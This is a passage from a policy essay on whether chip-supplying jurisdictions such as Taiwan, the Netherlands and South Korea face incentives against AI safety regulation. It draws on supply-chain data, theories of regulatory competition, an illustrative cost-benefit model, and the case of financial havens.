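# Do chokepoint jurisdictions have incentives against regulating AI safety?

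## What is a chokepoint jurisdiction, and why might it avoid AI safety rules?

Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the advanced logic chips that artificial intelligence (AI) requires, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Logic chips do a computer's calculations. Nearly all of Taiwan's most advanced ones come from one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose largest customers are American. The industry matters to Taiwan's government for security as well as income. China claims the island, few states recognise it diplomatically, and officials hope that countries that depend on its chips will want to keep it safe. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026), officials at a trade show around the beginning of September 2026 presented Taiwan as a democratic and reliable supplier for the AI boom and signalled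 that they would share the gains with friendly countries.

A government in that position has reason to consider its customers when it writes laws. If a strict AI safety law annoyed the companies that buy Taiwan's chips, they might look for another supplier, and Taiwan could lose some of its protection along with the business. But those companies will have almost no other supplier for some years, so perhaps Taiwan can pass whatever law it likes.

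A chokepoint jurisdiction is a state or territory that controls an input to frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) that buyers cannot soon get elsewhere. Taiwan is the clearest example, and the Netherlands and South Korea are two others. All three rely for their defence on a larger power, their patron, which in each case is the United States.

### The supply chain of an AI chip

Work on an AI chip begins with design. Engineers at Nvidia, or at cloud companies such as Google and Amazon that now design chips for their own use, use specialised software to design an accelerator, the type of processor that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. These companies own no factories that could make the chips. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, follows such a chip from design to the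 data centre.

The next requirement is lithography, which prints the circuit pattern on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that produce it. TSMC uses those machines in its factories. Light projects the pattern onto a coating on the wafer, chemicals etch it into the silicon, and the cycle repeats. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States, stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory, which passes data to the processor quickly. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Taiwanese contract manufacturers mount the units in servers, and a cloud company or AI developer installs the servers in a data centre.

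In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) compiled market shares for most of these steps as of July 2026. The table combines them with figures for the second quarter of 2026 from two other sources. *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports TrendForce's figure for contract chipmaking, and *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports Counterpoint Research's figures for memory revenue.

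| Step | Home of the leading firms | Share of the market | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | United States | Nvidia, about 86% | Akimitsu |
| Design software | Mainly the United States | Top three firms, 74% | Akimitsu |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | ASML, 100% | Akimitsu |
| Fabrication: advanced logic chips for AI | Taiwan | About 90% | Stimson Center |
| Fabrication: all contract chipmaking | Taiwan | TSMC, 72.5% | Focus Taiwan |
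| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK hynix, 50%; Samsung, 33% | Jie |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | TSMC, 90% | Akimitsu |
| Server assembly | Taiwan | Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn and Wistron among the largest | Marciniak |
| Cloud data centres | United States | Top three firms, 63% | Akimitsu |

Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. The nine-tenths figure for advanced fabrication is widely repeated, but Akimitsu's version (92 percent) comes from a 2021 study, and Liu's figure, in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, comes from a 2023 US government report. The cloud figure is based on companies' revenue, regardless of where their data centers are, so it is only a rough guide to which countries host the machines.

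AI developers compete with a fair number of rivals, but nearly all of them depend on the same few suppliers. Akimitsu measures concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding up the squares, which gives a monopoly a score of 10,000. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud services score only 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150, both below the US agencies' threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

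### What makes a chokepoint

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a policy analyst formerly at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes three tests for a chokepoint: the input has few substitutes, newcomers face high barriers to entry, and engineers cannot easily innovate around it. A large market share is not enough by itself, since buyers may be able to switch.

ASML passes all of them. Nobody else makes EUV machines. A newcomer would have to repeat research that cost tens of billions of dollars and master a light source in which a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, twice each. Canon has long invested in stamping the pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it, but has not found a stamp whose tiny features stay intact in use.

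TSMC comes close to the same standard. Its nearest rivals in contract chipmaking, Samsung and the Chinese company SMIC, had 5.9 and 5.4 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Money alone would not close the gap, because Taiwan's chip industry consists of more than 300 companies covering every stage from design to testing. That cluster and its workforce would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, according to the Stimson Center's analysis.

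Korean memory is a less clear case because the firms compete hard with one another. Samsung's share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue rose from 21 to 33 percent in a single quarter. By October, the investment bank Bernstein estimated from export statistics that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix, with third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). But a customer who dislikes Korean law gains nothing by switching between the two, and the only large alternative is Micron, with an 18 percent share. South Korea can therefore be a chokepoint even though neither company is one alone.

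The definition of a chokepoint should also include a time frame, because a supplier that is impossible to replace this year can be replaceable in ten years. In *Technological Chokepoints*, Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) judge a country's dependence partly by the cost of switching suppliers and the time it would take to replace one. Marciniak adds that a chokepoint tends to weaken once its owner uses it, or once buyers fear that the owner will, because buyers stockpile and governments subsidise domestic factories.

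A jurisdiction that controls one step of the supply chain can still depend on others for the rest. TSMC needs ASML's machines, gallium and germanium that come almost entirely from China, and helium. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium until the war in Iran halted production there in 2026. By Akimitsu's figures, China makes about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, so it is also a chokepoint jurisdiction. But China has no patron to please, so we can infer little about Taiwan's situation from China's.

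A small piece of arithmetic helps to show what buyers have to fear from a supplier. If an input accounts for a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ percent. Suppose the input makes up 5 percent of the cost of a server and a new regulation makes it 10 percent dearer. The server then costs 0.5 percent more, which few buyers would cross the world to avoid. Losing the input altogether would stop production. Akimitsu concludes from this reasoning that the danger in the minerals behind AI hardware lies in lost supply and hardly at all in price. It seems to follow that a rule which adds a little cost to a minor input should drive few customers away, whereas a rule that lets a government halt deliveries might alarm them a good deal. (The first half of that is less comforting for finished accelerators, which are a large part of what a data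 centre costs.)

### The silicon shield

The idea that chips protect Taiwan is called the silicon shield, after a book by the journalist Craig Addison, *Silicon Shield: Taiwan's Protection Against Chinese Attack*. According to Liu, Addison argued that Taiwan's dominance in making computer hardware gave the United States and other rich countries strong reasons to prevent an attack that would disrupt the world's electronics supply. Attacking Taiwan would also hurt China, whose own industries have long relied on TSMC.

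Liu points out that economic dependence does not automatically produce a reliable military commitment. Heavy dependence on Taiwan may also tempt a rival to coerce the island or seize its factories, and it encourages customers to build capacity elsewhere. Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that a dependence which reassures Taipei can look like a liability to the United States.

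RSIS's *Taiwan's Tech Titans* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, emphasizes a different condition, that the shield holds only while TSMC remains irreplaceable. The US government is trying to change that by getting domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of President Trump's term. Progress is slow, and as of May 2026 only one of TSMC's six planned Arizona plants was running. In July, though, TSMC announced a further $100 billion of American investment, and Taiwan's government responded that it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

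That response suggests that Taiwan's leaders take the shield seriously, and for AI regulation their belief matters more than the shield's real power to deter. A government that sees its main customers and its patron building a substitute in Arizona may be much more careful not to irritate them than one that is confident of keeping its customers. Doubts about the shield could therefore strengthen the motive to be permissive.

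### Which rules, and in which places

Here, an AI safety rule is a legal requirement on developers or deployers of AI systems that is meant to prevent serious harm. It might require a company to assess a model's risks before releasing it, have the model evaluated for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, or report serious incidents to a regulator. It might also ban certain dangerous capabilities. The term excludes copyright laws and subsidies for chip factories. It also excludes most export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them, because governments usually adopt these controls to hold back a rival, not to make AI systems safer.

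A chokepoint jurisdiction could impose safety duties through a domestic AI rule or a supply condition. A domestic rule, such as Taiwan's AI law, governs how people develop or use AI inside the jurisdiction's borders. A supply condition attaches to exported products and limits sales to certain buyers, or to buyers who follow certain safety practices. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why chips are well suited to supply conditions. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them, a regulator can count them, and large clusters of them are hard to hide. The options the paper discusses include hardware that several parties must unlock before a risky training run can begin, and an international registry of AI chips. Dutch and Taiwanese curbs on exports to China already show that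 suppliers can attach conditions to a sale, though those curbs serve purposes other than AI safety.

The two routes would have different consequences for Taiwan. If Taiwan required every company that trains a large model on the island to test it for dangerous abilities, the rule would not apply to an American developer that trains its models in Texas on chips from TSMC. The developer's chips would cost the same as before, so it would probably have little reason to move its orders to Samsung. If Taiwan instead refused to ship chips to developers that skipped such tests, the rule would immediately affect both the American developer and its government.

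Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are supplier jurisdictions because they make chips, memory or chipmaking machines. Host jurisdictions have the data centres that train or run AI models. South Korea and Taiwan are both, since they have data centres as well as chip factories. A host's domestic rules apply directly to the suppliers' customers, because those customers operate within its borders. Hosts also tend to have more competitors. Many countries can offer land and electricity for frontier compute (the large concentrations of advanced chips that the most capable models need), even if new power connections take years, whereas only the Netherlands can offer EUV machines.

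### The two hypotheses

On one view, chokepoint jurisdictions are permissive because they fear losing customers. A few American companies buy much of TSMC's advanced output. They cannot leave today, but they are already deciding where to place orders five years from now, and every order that goes to another country slightly weakens Taiwan's "silicon shield". If those companies dislike strict AI rules, a cautious government will avoid imposing them, even if the companies make no threats. The companies can also complain to Washington, which a government that counts on American protection can hardly ignore.

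The rival view is that indispensability leaves these places freer to regulate than others. Countries hoping to attract AI developers have to worry that they will go next door, but a country whose product has no substitute doesn't have that worry for as long as that remains true. Sim and colleagues advise governments that control a chokepoint to hold it in reserve as a deterrent, which assumes that it gives them real leverage. But Dylan, drawing on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, concludes that ASML alone gave the Netherlands little leverage over the United States in their talks on exports to China. This is evidence against the rival view for supply conditions, but much less so for domestic rules, since a state that can't change American policy may still be able to require AI companies on its own soil to report incidents.

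The views make different predictions. If fear of customers drives policy, chokepoint jurisdictions should have weaker AI rules than similar countries without a chokepoint, and their officials or industry groups should bring up chip customers when they argue for leniency. If being indispensable frees them to regulate, their rules should be at least as strict as those of their peers. A lenient law alone would not show that fear of customers drives policy, because governments also have more ordinary reasons to go easy on AI. Taiwan's Ten AI Initiatives Promotion Plan, which President Lai's administration announced in January 2026, aims to spread AI through an economy short of workers and to build domestic computing capacity and expertise. A government with those aims might well write a light AI law even if it had no chip industry to protect.

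## When does fear of losing customers lead a state to weaken its rules?

Economists and lawyers use the term regulatory competition when states set rules partly to attract or keep mobile business. They have argued about it since the 1950s, mostly over taxes, company law and pollution. In the worst case it becomes a race to the bottom, where each state weakens its rules because the others do. Whether that happens depends a good deal on how easily customers can leave and on who suffers when the rules are weak.

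### Competition for residents and companies

The founding paper, Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), is optimistic. Tiebout asked how a town can learn which public services people want when they will understate their wishes in the hope that others pay. He answered that people reveal their wishes by moving. A family with children picks the suburb with good schools, someone else picks the town with a municipal golf course, and each town ends up with residents who like its mix of taxes and services.

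The result depends on strict assumptions: people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and live on dividends, so jobs do not tie them down, and no town's services help or harm its neighbours. Tiebout himself relaxed some of these, including free movement. If lifeguards across the country win higher wages, taxes rise in towns with beaches, but a resident who cares little for beaches will leave only if the tax saving is worth the cost of moving. He also accepted that neighbouring towns may need a shared government where spillovers are large, such as the benefit from a nearby town spraying its elms against disease or the harm from its poor policing.

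AI safety badly violates the assumption about spillovers. If a Taiwanese law made an American developer more careful, nearly all the people it protected would live outside Taiwan. Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, gives the general rule for federal systems: states provide too little of anything that also benefits non-residents, because non-residents do not count in local politics. A state might therefore under-regulate AI even without any competition, because it would bear the burden of a rule and receive little of the benefit.

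The classic dispute about competition between jurisdictions comes from American company law. A company may incorporate in any state, wherever it operates, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and its shareholders. In 1974 William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), observed that 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange had incorporated in Delaware. Corporate services brought in about a quarter of the state's revenue. According to *Delaware as Demon* (Loewenstein, 2000), Cary argued that Delaware's legislature and courts favour managers at shareholders' expense because managers decide where to incorporate, and that if another state offers managers more, Delaware has to match it. He wanted federal minimum standards to stop states from competing in this way.

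Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked investors. Investors who dislike a state's law pay less for shares in companies incorporated there. Those companies face a higher cost of capital and earn less, and their share price falls. A low share price makes a takeover more likely, and the new owner can dismiss the managers and reincorporate in a state with better law. Managers who foresee this choose a state whose law investors like, so competition pushes states to improve their law.

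So Winter's argument works only if the people harmed by a weak rule can penalize the party that is free to move. Shareholders can do that by paying less for a company's shares. People at risk from a badly tested AI model have no comparable way to penalize a developer that buys chips in Taiwan. The developer might bear some of the harm through lawsuits or lost sales, but most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on strangers. Cary's account therefore seems the better guide for AI safety wherever customers can leave.

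The evidence from company law is mixed, though Romano reads most of it as supporting Winter. Some studies found that Delaware companies had a higher market value relative to their assets than companies elsewhere, but in one of them the gap was no longer statistically significant in the latest years. Laws that hinder hostile takeovers are an exception, because they spread quickly even though a study of 40 such statutes in 26 states found that they lowered share prices by 0.4 percent on average. This exception is consistent with Winter's reasoning, since these laws weaken the takeover threat that was supposed to keep managers acting in shareholders' interests.

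Other scholars doubt that the states compete much. Loewenstein points out that companies choose where to operate based on labour, taxes and nearness to markets, not corporate law. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argue that no state except Delaware stands to gain meaningful revenue from incorporations or takes significant steps to attract them. Romano answers that the other states compete defensively, revising their codes to keep local companies from leaving, and that Delaware revises its own code in response.

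Recent events suggest that a government can act on this fear when very few companies have left. Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada passed laws to lure companies, and Delaware responded with a law that limited shareholders' access to company records and gave managers more protection. According to MarketBeat, Delaware wanted to protect $2.2 billion a year in franchise tax, the annual charge on companies incorporated there. But there had been no mass exodus. *The race for corporate America* (Anderson, 2026) reports 29 announced moves to Nevada and Texas by the middle of 2026, after 36 in all of 2025, while Delaware remained the legal home of two-thirds of American companies. The law firm Foley & Lardner found that most of the public companies that proposed leaving between January 2024 and March 2026 had a founder in charge or a controlling shareholder. Outside investors have the least influence over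 such companies, so it is unsurprising that Winter's mechanism did not hold them back.

### Small states and large markets

A country's size affects whether it gains by undercutting its neighbour. *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) models two countries of different sizes that set sales taxes, with shoppers free to cross the border to buy where the tax is lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country of 1 million shoppers and its neighbour of 50 million both charge a tax of 20 on each purchase. If the small country cuts its tax to 15 and attracts 2.5 million of its neighbour's shoppers, its revenue rises from 20 million to 52.5 million. If the large country makes the same cut and attracts every shopper from the small one, its revenue falls from 1 billion to 765 million. The small country undercuts because it gives up little revenue at home and can attract many shoppers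 from abroad.

Kanbur and Keen found that this difference in size harms both countries when they don't cooperate. They also found that the small country loses if both adopt a common rate anywhere between the two they would choose alone, but both gain from a minimum rate in that range. A small state may therefore resist full harmonisation and still have good reason to accept a minimum.

Taiwan is small, but its position is somewhat different. It already has most of its market, so it has few customers left to win by undercutting its rivals and many to lose. It also sells a better product than they do, and *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices* (Yaşar, 2025) shows how much that sort of difference matters. Kanbur and Keen had assumed that producers in both countries charge the same price before tax. Without that assumption, the model has several possible outcomes,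 and in some of them the small country's residents shop in the large one. A minimum tax can then even reduce a country's revenue. A small state therefore doesn't necessarily have to compete through lax rules.

Large markets can raise standards elsewhere. David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state whose strict limits on car exhaust spread well beyond it. A carmaker that wants to sell in a strict market has to build cleaner cars, and then has less reason to oppose the same rule at home. In *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, Vogel and Kagan present this as a challenge to the belief that economic integration lowers standards. According to the abstract, virtually all scholars who have examined that belief dispute it. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found supporting evidence in developing countries' exports of cars and parts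 to countries with stricter emission standards.

The European Union does something similar on a larger scale, which Bradford (2012) calls the Brussels Effect. It sets market-access conditions, which are rules that a large market imposes on anyone who wants to trade with it, wherever they are based. Two of Bradford's requirements for this effect matter most here. First, the rule must target something that cannot move. Investors can take their capital elsewhere, but Europe's consumers stay in Europe, so a company that wants to sell to them must accept European rules. Second, the company must find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make separate versions.

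A chokepoint jurisdiction controls access to a supplier, whereas Brussels controls access to buyers. A developer that dislikes European law can forgo European sales and go on training models, but one that gives up Taiwanese fabrication has hardly any chips to train on. The separate-versions requirement may also be easy to satisfy, because a developer that trains one model for the whole world has to make it safe only once. However, Taiwan's power may be less durable than Europe's, since Europe will still have its consumers in twenty years but Taiwan may have lost its near-monopoly.

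### Assets that cannot move

Delaware worries about losing companies despite its dominance because much of its company law is easy to copy. Another legislature can pass the same statute in a single session. Romano uses this to explain why a state with most of the market can behave as if it had many competitors. If newcomers could enter easily, the possibility that they will is enough. A leading state has also lost its position before, when New Jersey tightened its company law early in the twentieth century and Delaware took its place.

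Other governments can't copy TSMC by passing a law, so Taiwan should escape the competitive pressure that Delaware faces for as long as the barrier to entry stays high. In *The Structure of Regulatory Competition* (2004), the political scientist Dale Murphy put specialised assets at the centre of his theory. A company can credibly threaten to leave if its assets would work equally well elsewhere, and this puts pressure on governments to weaken their rules. The threat is much weaker when the company has invested heavily in assets that would lose their value if it moved.

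But customers know that they are vulnerable too, which gives the state a reason to hold back that has little to do with present competition. A company that incorporates in Delaware has to trust that future legislatures will not take its fees and then spoil the law. Romano argues that companies trust Delaware because it has so much to lose. Franchise taxes averaged 17 percent of its tax revenue between 1966 and 2000, which makes the state, in her word, a "hostage" to its success. Its constitution also protects companies by requiring two-thirds of both houses to approve any change to the corporation code.

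Taiwan has a comparable need to reassure its customers. Existing chip factories cannot move abroad, so the government could regulate them quite heavily without losing them. But TSMC must decide where to build each new factory, and customers who fear that Taiwan's government will one day exploit their dependence will press the company to build the next one in Arizona. A prudent government might therefore restrain itself early to show customers that they can safely depend on Taiwan. However, customers probably most want a promise that deliveries will continue, and Taiwan could keep that promise while regulating AI at home as strictly as it liked.

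### The patron's influence

Research on economic power between states adds a threat from other governments to the threat from customers discussed so far. Akimitsu traces the idea to Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit the dependence this creates. In 2019 Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states "weaponise" the central points of economic networks within their jurisdiction. Such a state can deny its adversaries access, which they call the chokepoint effect, or gather information from whatever passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

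By that account Taiwan should be powerful, but Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger give a reason for doubt. In their model, a dominant state extracts concessions by coordinating threats across many economic relationships at once. Taiwan has very strong leverage, but only in chips. The United States, which also guarantees Taiwan's safety, could answer a condition on chip sales with tariffs, restrictions on technology or delays in arms deliveries.

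Hirschman's reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. A small state that wants protection might subsidise its exports so that larger states depend on it, accepting less income now in return for customers who never develop an alternative. Lenient regulation can act as such a subsidy if it makes the exported product cheaper or easier to buy. A weak domestic AI rule hardly does either, because it does not apply to developers who train their models abroad. Taiwan could deepen its customers' dependence far more effectively with cheap electricity for chip factories.

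Claims about a patron's influence are hard to test, as another dispute over Delaware shows. The law professor Mark Roe argued that Delaware's real competitor is the federal government. Because Congress could override Delaware's company law at any time, he argued, Delaware passes only laws that Congress will tolerate. Romano objects that any outcome would confirm this theory. If Congress leaves a Delaware law alone, Roe can always say that Delaware must have done what Congress wanted.

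She looks instead at what people said when Delaware debated a takeover law. SEC officials told the legislature that they opposed the bill and thought federal law would override it, but it passed anyway. Speakers at the hearings talked about other states' laws and the franchise taxes Delaware might lose. Only one lawyer, late in the process, expressed concern about federal intervention. Records of debates on AI laws can be checked in the same way for signs of deference to Washington and fear of losing chip customers.

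### AI regulation as a game between states and firms

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *AI regulation* (2025). They begin with a single country whose government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Finally, companies can withdraw from the country, as Google and Meta did from China. The game can therefore end in no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

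When many countries regulate at once, companies can set them against one another. The four possible outcomes are separate national regimes that tolerate some evasion, harmonised rules, one large market's rules spreading everywhere (the Brussels effect), and a fragmented world in which companies need a different product for each country. Countries that diverge lose economies of scale, while countries with open borders and different rules invite regulatory flight, in which business moves to places with weaker rules. Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on independence over things like computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate selectively, particularly among allies of the United States. They consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term, and note that Meta and Apple have already delayed or avoided launching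 AI models in Europe.

The game is about countries that want to attract AI companies or buy from them. It doesn't really cover countries that sell those companies an essential input. A developer that withdraws from France deprives the French of a product, but one that stops using Taiwan's chip factories loses its own hardware, so the threat to withdraw is much less useful against Taiwan. The game therefore describes host jurisdictions better than supplier jurisdictions.

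A state can weaken a rule by failing to enforce it. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of European data-protection law, which Ireland could not rewrite by itself. Anyone who compares AI laws only by their text could miss this sort of leniency.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how these forces combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a state adds a rule if

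hB + P > (π + σ)e.

The left side is what the state gains. B is the rule's benefit to the whole world, h is the share of that benefit that the state's own people receive, and P is the patron's reward, which is negative if the patron punishes the state. The right side is what the state loses. It loses e percentage points of its customers, and each point is worth π in income and σ in security. If the state doesn't believe in a silicon shield, σ = 0.

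Let π = 2, σ = 3, B = 500, h = 0.01 and P = 0. (A share of 1 percent is high for Taiwan, which has about 0.3 percent of the world's people.) The left side is then 5, and the state loses 5 for each percentage point of customers who leave, so it will tolerate a loss of up to 1 point. If it cared only about income, it would lose 2 per point and tolerate a loss of up to 2.5 points. The security motive therefore stops the state from adopting rules that would drive away between 1 and 2.5 percent of customers. With or without that motive, the state would adopt rules that drive away fewer customers and reject rules that drive away more.

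Now suppose that a rule would eventually drive away 4 percent of customers. The state would bear the entire loss of 20. The world as a whole would gain 500, twenty-five times as much, but the state would receive only a hundredth of that gain, or 5. It therefore rejects the rule unless its patron offers a reward of more than 15.

| Situation | Gain (hB + P) | Customers lost | Cost | Does the state add the rule? |
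|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run: customers can hardly leave | 5 | 0.2 points | 1 | Yes |
| Long run: customers have found substitutes | 5 | 4 points | 20 | No |
| Long run, no security motive (σ = 0) | 5 | 4 points | 8 | No |
| Long run, patron offers 16 | 21 | 4 points | 20 | Yes |
| Short run, patron punishes by 5 | 0 | 0.2 points | 1 | No |
| Domestic rule with B = 10 and h = 0.8 | 8 | 0.2 points | 1 | Yes |

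The two hypotheses about chokepoint jurisdictions differ because of the contrast between the short run and the long run. While customers have nowhere else to go, e is close to zero and the state can regulate as it pleases. As substitutes appear, e grows. A government that cares only about the next election will give more weight to the short run than one that worries about an invasion in fifteen years. If the state receives the benefit now but discounts the later loss of 4 points to a quarter of its value, the total cost comes to 5, which equals the benefit, and the state has no reason to prefer either choice.

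A patron that opposes a rule can block it even when customers can't switch suppliers, as the fifth row shows. A domestic rule is much more likely to be adopted than a supply condition because most of its benefits stay in the country and it barely affects chip buyers, even though it does less good in total.

The formula is linear, so each lost percentage point does the same harm as the one before. This is probably its least realistic feature. The silicon shield might survive a fall in Taiwan's share from 90 to 75 percent almost undamaged, then collapse quickly once the United States could get by without the island. A government that does not know where that threshold lies may try to keep every point. One loss can also make the next easier, because a large customer that leaves takes engineers and suppliers with it. The model's terms are not really independent either, because a patron that needs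 Taiwan less may also reward it less.

B might even be negative for a badly designed rule. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between improving their systems' performance and making them safe. When two identical developers compete, a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely only if gains in performance make safety sufficiently harder to achieve. Specifically, a 1 percent gain in performance must reduce safety by more than α/β percent, where α measures how strongly safety responds to the computing power spent on it and β does the same for performance. If α and β are both 0.5, the loss must exceed 1 percent. A rule that only made chips more expensive could therefore leave the world less safe, which is an argument for conditions that require particular safety practices.

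### Substitutes and successive inputs

The size of e depends heavily on how the sellers are related. Ship registries are substitutes, because a shipowner needs only one flag and can get it from any of dozens of countries. If nine registries demand safer ships and the tenth doesn't, owners who want to avoid the expense can register with the tenth. That can defeat the purpose of the other nine's rules, and it gives each of the nine a reason to relax its own standard.

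An AI accelerator needs lithography, fabrication and memory, so a developer that fails a condition at one step gains nothing from leniency at the others. If the Netherlands required that chips made on its lithography machines go only to developers that test their models for dangerous abilities, South Korea could not attract developers that don't by dropping a similar requirement for memory, because they would still have no processors to use it with.

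Undercutting is still possible between rivals at the same step. Samsung could offer to make the chips that Taiwan refused to make, within the limits of its technology and capacity, and Micron could replace some Korean memory. Nobody could replace ASML for now, but a condition on its new machines would take time to have an effect because it would not stop the machines already in Taiwan's factories. Data centres are much more like ship registries, so the jurisdictions that host them have more reason than suppliers to fear being undercut.

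Economic theory even suggests that states at successive stages of a supply chain might regulate too much. Akimitsu cites a 1950 result by Joseph Spengler that a chain of monopolists, each selling to the next, produces less and charges more than a single company that owned the whole chain. Each monopolist adds its own profit margin without counting the sales the others lose as a result. Safety rules could accumulate in the same way. If a Dutch condition reduced demand for AI chips, Taiwan and South Korea would lose orders too, and the Dutch government would have little reason to count those losses. The Taiwanese and South Korean governments would surely complain that the condition was too strict, but they could not profit by being lax themselves.

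Each supplier may, however, prefer to let another impose the condition and face the anger of customers and Washington, since one condition is enough to bind the whole chain. With h at 0.01 for every supplier, none volunteers. The outcome looks like a race to the bottom, although no supplier has undercut another. These suppliers need someone to share the burden of going first, rather than a way to stop rivals from offering weaker rules, which is what governments in a race need.

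### What the cases should show

If this reasoning is right, rules should weaken most in finance and shipping, where many jurisdictions sell nearly the same service and customers can switch easily. The jurisdictions that rely most on the income should be the most lenient. Standards should recover mainly when a large market or a powerful state penalizes leniency. If small financial centres or ship registries often tightened their rules on their own and kept their customers, fear of losing customers would matter less than the theory implies.

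With chip exports, by contrast, a supplier that restricts sales should keep its remaining customers for the first few years and lose them later only where somebody has built a substitute. If customers left quickly, that would mean the supplier was never much of a chokepoint. Where the patron holds most of the power, its demands should shape the timing and content of restrictions more than the supplier's commercial interests do.

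The model predicts that a chokepoint state's domestic AI laws will be about as strict as those of comparable countries. Unenforced laws would count against this prediction as much as clearly weaker ones. But leniency in South Korea or Taiwan could aim more to attract data centres than to protect chip sales. The model also predicts that states will rarely attach AI safety conditions to what they supply unless their patron supports them. We could learn little from the absence of such conditions alone, because a state might decline to impose them for fear of losing customers, out of deference to Washington, or because most of the benefit would go to foreigners.

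## What do financial havens show?

Financial havens are states and territories, usually small, that attract foreign money with low taxes, secrecy or light supervision. Guernsey, the Cayman Islands and Switzerland have all earned part of their income this way. Their customers can leave easily, so the theory predicts that havens will keep their rules weak until a larger state penalizes them for leniency.

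### How a haven earns its living

Much of the business of financial havens is moving companies' profits on paper. Suppose a multinational owns a factory in a high-tax country. Its subsidiary in a haven lends the factory money, the factory deducts the interest from its taxable profit, and the subsidiary receives the interest almost tax-free. The subsidiary might instead own a patent and charge the factory for using it. Tax authorities require companies to set such charges at the price unrelated firms would agree on, but a patent is unique, so that price is hard to determine.

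Individuals have more use for secrecy. French banks automatically report their customers' investment income to the French tax authorities, but Swiss banks traditionally did not, so France had to rely on taxpayers to declare that income honestly. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) cites an estimate that about 8 percent of households' financial wealth worldwide is held in havens.

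In an example with invented numbers, a company shifts $10 billion of profit from a country of 60 million people, which taxes it at 25 percent, to an island of 60,000 people, which taxes it at 1 percent. The island gains $100 million, or about $1,700 for each resident. The large country loses $2.5 billion, or about $42 for each resident, and the company keeps the remaining $2.4 billion. Losing the revenue would hurt the island's voters badly, and they bear none of the large country's loss.

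*Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006) sets out a further reason, from economic theory, for small countries to be lenient. A small country can't change the return that foreign investors could earn elsewhere, so if it taxes them, they invest less, and local wages and land prices fall. Its residents would be better off if the government taxed them directly and left foreign capital untaxed. Haven economies did grow faster than the world as a whole between 1982 and 1999, at 3.3 percent a year per person compared with 1.4 percent.

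The argument depends, however, on investors earning no more in this country than they could elsewhere. A government with rich mineral deposits can tax the companies that mine them, because the ore can't move. Dharmapala and Hines note that a large existing concentration of industry may give a country the same advantage. They also found that havens have far fewer natural resources than other countries, as we would expect if countries with other ways to attract investors have less need to be lenient. Taiwan's chip industry is such a concentration, so Taiwan may have some room to be strict even if Guernsey has reason to be lenient.

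### Which countries become havens

If being a haven pays so well, it is odd that only about 40 countries and territories have become one. To find out why, Dharmapala and Hines used 2004 data on 209 countries and territories, including 33 havens. They averaged several scores for the quality of government, including political stability, the rule of law and control of corruption, on a scale where the world average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Havens averaged 0.73 and other countries −0.13.

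Part of that gap reflects wealth, so the analysis controlled for income, population and distance from the main sources of capital. Better-governed countries were still much more likely to be havens. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, improving governance from Brazil's level to Portugal's raised the estimated probability of being a haven from 24 to 63 percent.

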